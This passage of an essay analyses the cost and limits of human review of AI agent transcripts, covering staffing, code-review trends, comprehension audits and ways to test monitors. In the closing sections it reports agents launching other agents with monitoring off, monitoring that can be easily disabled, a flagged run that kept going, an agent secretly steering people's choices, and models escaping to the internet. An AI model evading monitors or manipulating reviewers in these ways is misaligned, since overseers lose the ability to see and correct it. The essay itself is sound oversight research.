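The table shows how many people Anthropic would need for different amounts of review. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's counts of flags and of transcripts read, and infer the total volume. The ten-minute reviews and 40-hour weeks are assumptions. The last column uses the $111 an hour that Mercor says its experts earn on average.

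| Transcripts reviewed each week | Number | Full-time reviewers | Weekly pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current human review | 50 | 0.2 | $925 |
| Random sample for measuring a 2% rate | 3,000 | 13 | $56,000 |
| Every flag | 100,000 | 417 | $1.85 million |
| A random 1% of all transcripts | 500,000 to 1 million | 2,083 to 4,167 | $9 million to $19 million |
| Every transcript | 50 to 100 million | 208,000 to 417,000 | $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion |

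Current human review would take one person about a day a week, or two or three people full time if each transcript took 109 minutes. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts a week would be 60 times as much reading, but a small team could still do it. Reading every flagged transcript would take a large department, and reading all transcripts would take as many people as live in a city.

The time each review takes matters as much as the number of transcripts. Reading every flag would take 42 people if a person could dismiss each one in a minute, but about 4,500 if each took 109 minutes. The table's figures are also based on reviewers reading for 40 hours a week. If meetings and fatigue, which makes long sessions less reliable, limited them to 25 hours, the work would take 667 people instead of 417.

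Reviewing a random 1% sample is a poor use of several thousand reviewers. It would measure a common problem far more precisely than anyone needs and would miss 99% of the individual failures. Reviewing everything the monitors flag would take a tenth to a fifth as many people and would probably find many more real problems, because the monitors have already screened for them.

But a small random sample can't rule out rare sabotage. If all 3,000 transcripts sampled in a week were clean, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%. Nearly 50,000 of 50 million transcripts could still be bad.

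### Paying for the reviewers

At Mercor's average rate, reading every flag would cost about $96 million a year in pay, and the random 1% sample would cost between $480 million and $960 million. These figures exclude recruitment, management and the recruiter's fee.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with its models. If each exchange took a minute, the total would be 2.2 million hours. That work would cost about $69 million at the $31 an hour that Mercor gives for AI trainers in general, or $246 million at the expert rate. The one-minute figure is a guess, so the real cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

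Reading every flag would take about 870,000 hours a year, which is less than half of that estimate, so Anthropic has probably organised human work on a larger scale before. But those contractors mostly held conversations with models, whereas someone reviewing an internal agent needs to understand the company's code and experiments, and would also see its secrets. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic's report says that many vendors couldn't have screened out even moderately dangerous people. Finding 417 trusted engineers who know a company's systems would be much harder than hiring 417 contractors, which the company could do fairly quickly.

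### When reviewers have more code to read

Code review provides some evidence of what happens when output grows faster than the time available to check it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied public AI projects from 224 organisations. They counted between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that its maintainers have accepted) in each quarter studied.

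Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, and by 202% among contributors with evidence of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, but the true share is probably higher because many people who use AI leave no trace of it.

People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use. The review rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. The gap may therefore come from a few very active contributors rather than a general habit of approving AI-written code without reading it.

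Human review was worse for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 accepted pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about 50% of such accounts' work in early 2024 and less than 30% later. The later figure is 40% if the comparison is limited to projects active throughout.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for pull requests without detected AI use and to 36% for those with it. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

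A less worrying explanation is that reviewers may be working about as hard as before, but on much more code. If a contributor produces 2.83 times as much code and gets 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. With AI use, the same calculation gives a rise of about 9%. The figures are medians and pooled averages, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, because clean code needs fewer of them and an AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems.

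If output triples while reviewing hours stay fixed, reviewers have to read a third of the share they read before, read three times as fast, or do some of both. In these projects, people mostly changed how closely they reviewed code rather than whether they reviewed it, which an audit rate alone would not have shown.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or engineering work and ask the people responsible to explain it. For example, they might pick a change to a training method that took hundreds of agent runs. The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about 90 minutes. The team can use AI to find and display its work but not to produce answers.

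The team has to show a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the process, and reasonable familiarity with the results. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody can fully do that yet. Someone on the team has to be able to answer questions about each important point, but no single person needs to know everything. The auditors give the team short notice so that it can't learn the material just for the meeting.

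If the team fails, it has to stop developing the work, and the company has to pause any release that depends on that work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can have its authority to release anything suspended. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to protect individuals from punishment, because staff who fear for their jobs would try harder to hide what they don't know.

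The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much code the agents write. By the same calculation as for random spot checks, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure if 25% of work would fail, but the same chance takes 90 audits if only 5% would. Audits are therefore best for detecting when a whole organisation is losing track of what its agents do.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits over three months. They estimate that it would take two full-time auditors about 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff 150 hours, not counting onboarding and system access. The auditors would therefore spend roughly 45 hours on each audit. In the same 1,000 hours, reviewers could read 6,000 transcripts at ten minutes each, but they would learn little about whether the staff understood the work.

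Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier company. Even if all 22 audits went well, the share of work that would fail one could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. Bodkin and colleagues also concede that a clean pilot could mean either that the team understands its work or that the audit can't detect when it doesn't. And people can understand a project and still approve something dangerous, so the audits would have to accompany checks of the outputs themselves.

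### Why experts could become the bottleneck

Human review already slows some work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that review is already the bottleneck at the company. Pistillo and colleagues also quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would make the sessions five times as fast. Some of the wait must come from people being in meetings or asleep rather than from experts working through difficult reviews, but it creates the same incentive to remove people from the process.

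The supply of good reviewers could also shrink. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who didn't. If using AI has the same effect on experienced engineers, companies will have fewer people who can review an agent's work without relying on another agent.

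A sudden incident would put the most pressure on reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that 5,000 flags would take about two years to clear at 50 a week. This probably exaggerates the problem, as they partly acknowledge, because a company can reassign staff in an emergency. At ten minutes per flag, 21 people could clear the backlog in a week, though an agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

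More reviewers don't always make the response faster. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Clear authority to stop the run might have helped more than another expert.

People may also approve what an agent recommends without really judging it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. To interpret that figure, we would need to know how often people would have chosen the same option anyway. Still, if experts mostly follow the agent's recommendation, doubling their hours won't double independent oversight.

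### Why automated review might be enough

Some searches are too large to do without automated review. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes an automated search for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million for closer review, and Anthropic then used its own models and tools for examining models' internal activity. At ten minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 40,000 working years to review the full set and 770 to review the 9.2 million.

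It also found one of the incidents about seven months late, in August rather than January. After such a delay, people can still learn what went wrong, but it is far too late to stop it. Monitors that run while agents work can respond in minutes, as in the OpenAI incident, but only to behaviour they can detect.

Expert time would not be much of a bottleneck if monitors caught nearly every flaw and raised few false alarms. Experts would then mainly have to check that the monitors still worked. They could do this by planting known flaws, such as a hidden weakness in a code change, and counting how many the monitors missed. If experts planted 300 flaws and the monitors caught them all, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 1% for flaws of that type. Experts would have to design realistic flaws but wouldn't have to search millions of transcripts for natural ones.

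The test should cover the whole process. If monitors flag 95% of real problems, the automated filter keeps 90% of those, and people recognise 80% of what reaches them, the process catches

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68%.

Apollo Research has tested monitors at both Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent transcripts. But Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate the summaries and human review, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. US airports already test screeners by showing them fake weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories have to analyse test samples whose results the examiners already know.

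Anthropic's filter would be a good first thing to check, since it removes about 99.95% of flags before anyone reads them. Reading 300 of the discarded flags at random would take 50 hours. If all 300 were false alarms, at most about 1% of discarded flags would be real problems, which could still mean 1,000 a week. Lowering that limit to ten a week would require reading 30,000 discarded flags and finding only false alarms, which would take 125 people a week. The company could instead spread those reviews over two years, but only if neither the filter nor the agents changed much in that time.

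These checks work only on activity that the monitor records. Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, and some OpenAI agents have launched other agents with monitoring switched off. The Next Web reports a similar gap in Anthropic's human feedback work, where a setting meant for internal use disabled the safety filters and the logging of dangerous exchanges. More experts reading flags would not have found those exchanges, because nothing flagged them. To find such gaps, engineers have to compare the monitor's records with an independent list of everything that ran, much as accountants start from delivery records to find unrecorded sales.

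Some developers want to automate AI research without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues argue that people should have to understand and approve the work until someone can show that automated review is adequate. They point out that the developers behind two such efforts, one of them at a startup called Recursive, admit that safety is still an unsolved research problem. Requiring human approval seems reasonable for major decisions such as releasing a model, which are few enough for experts to study for days, but people can't review each of 50 million transcripts a week this way.
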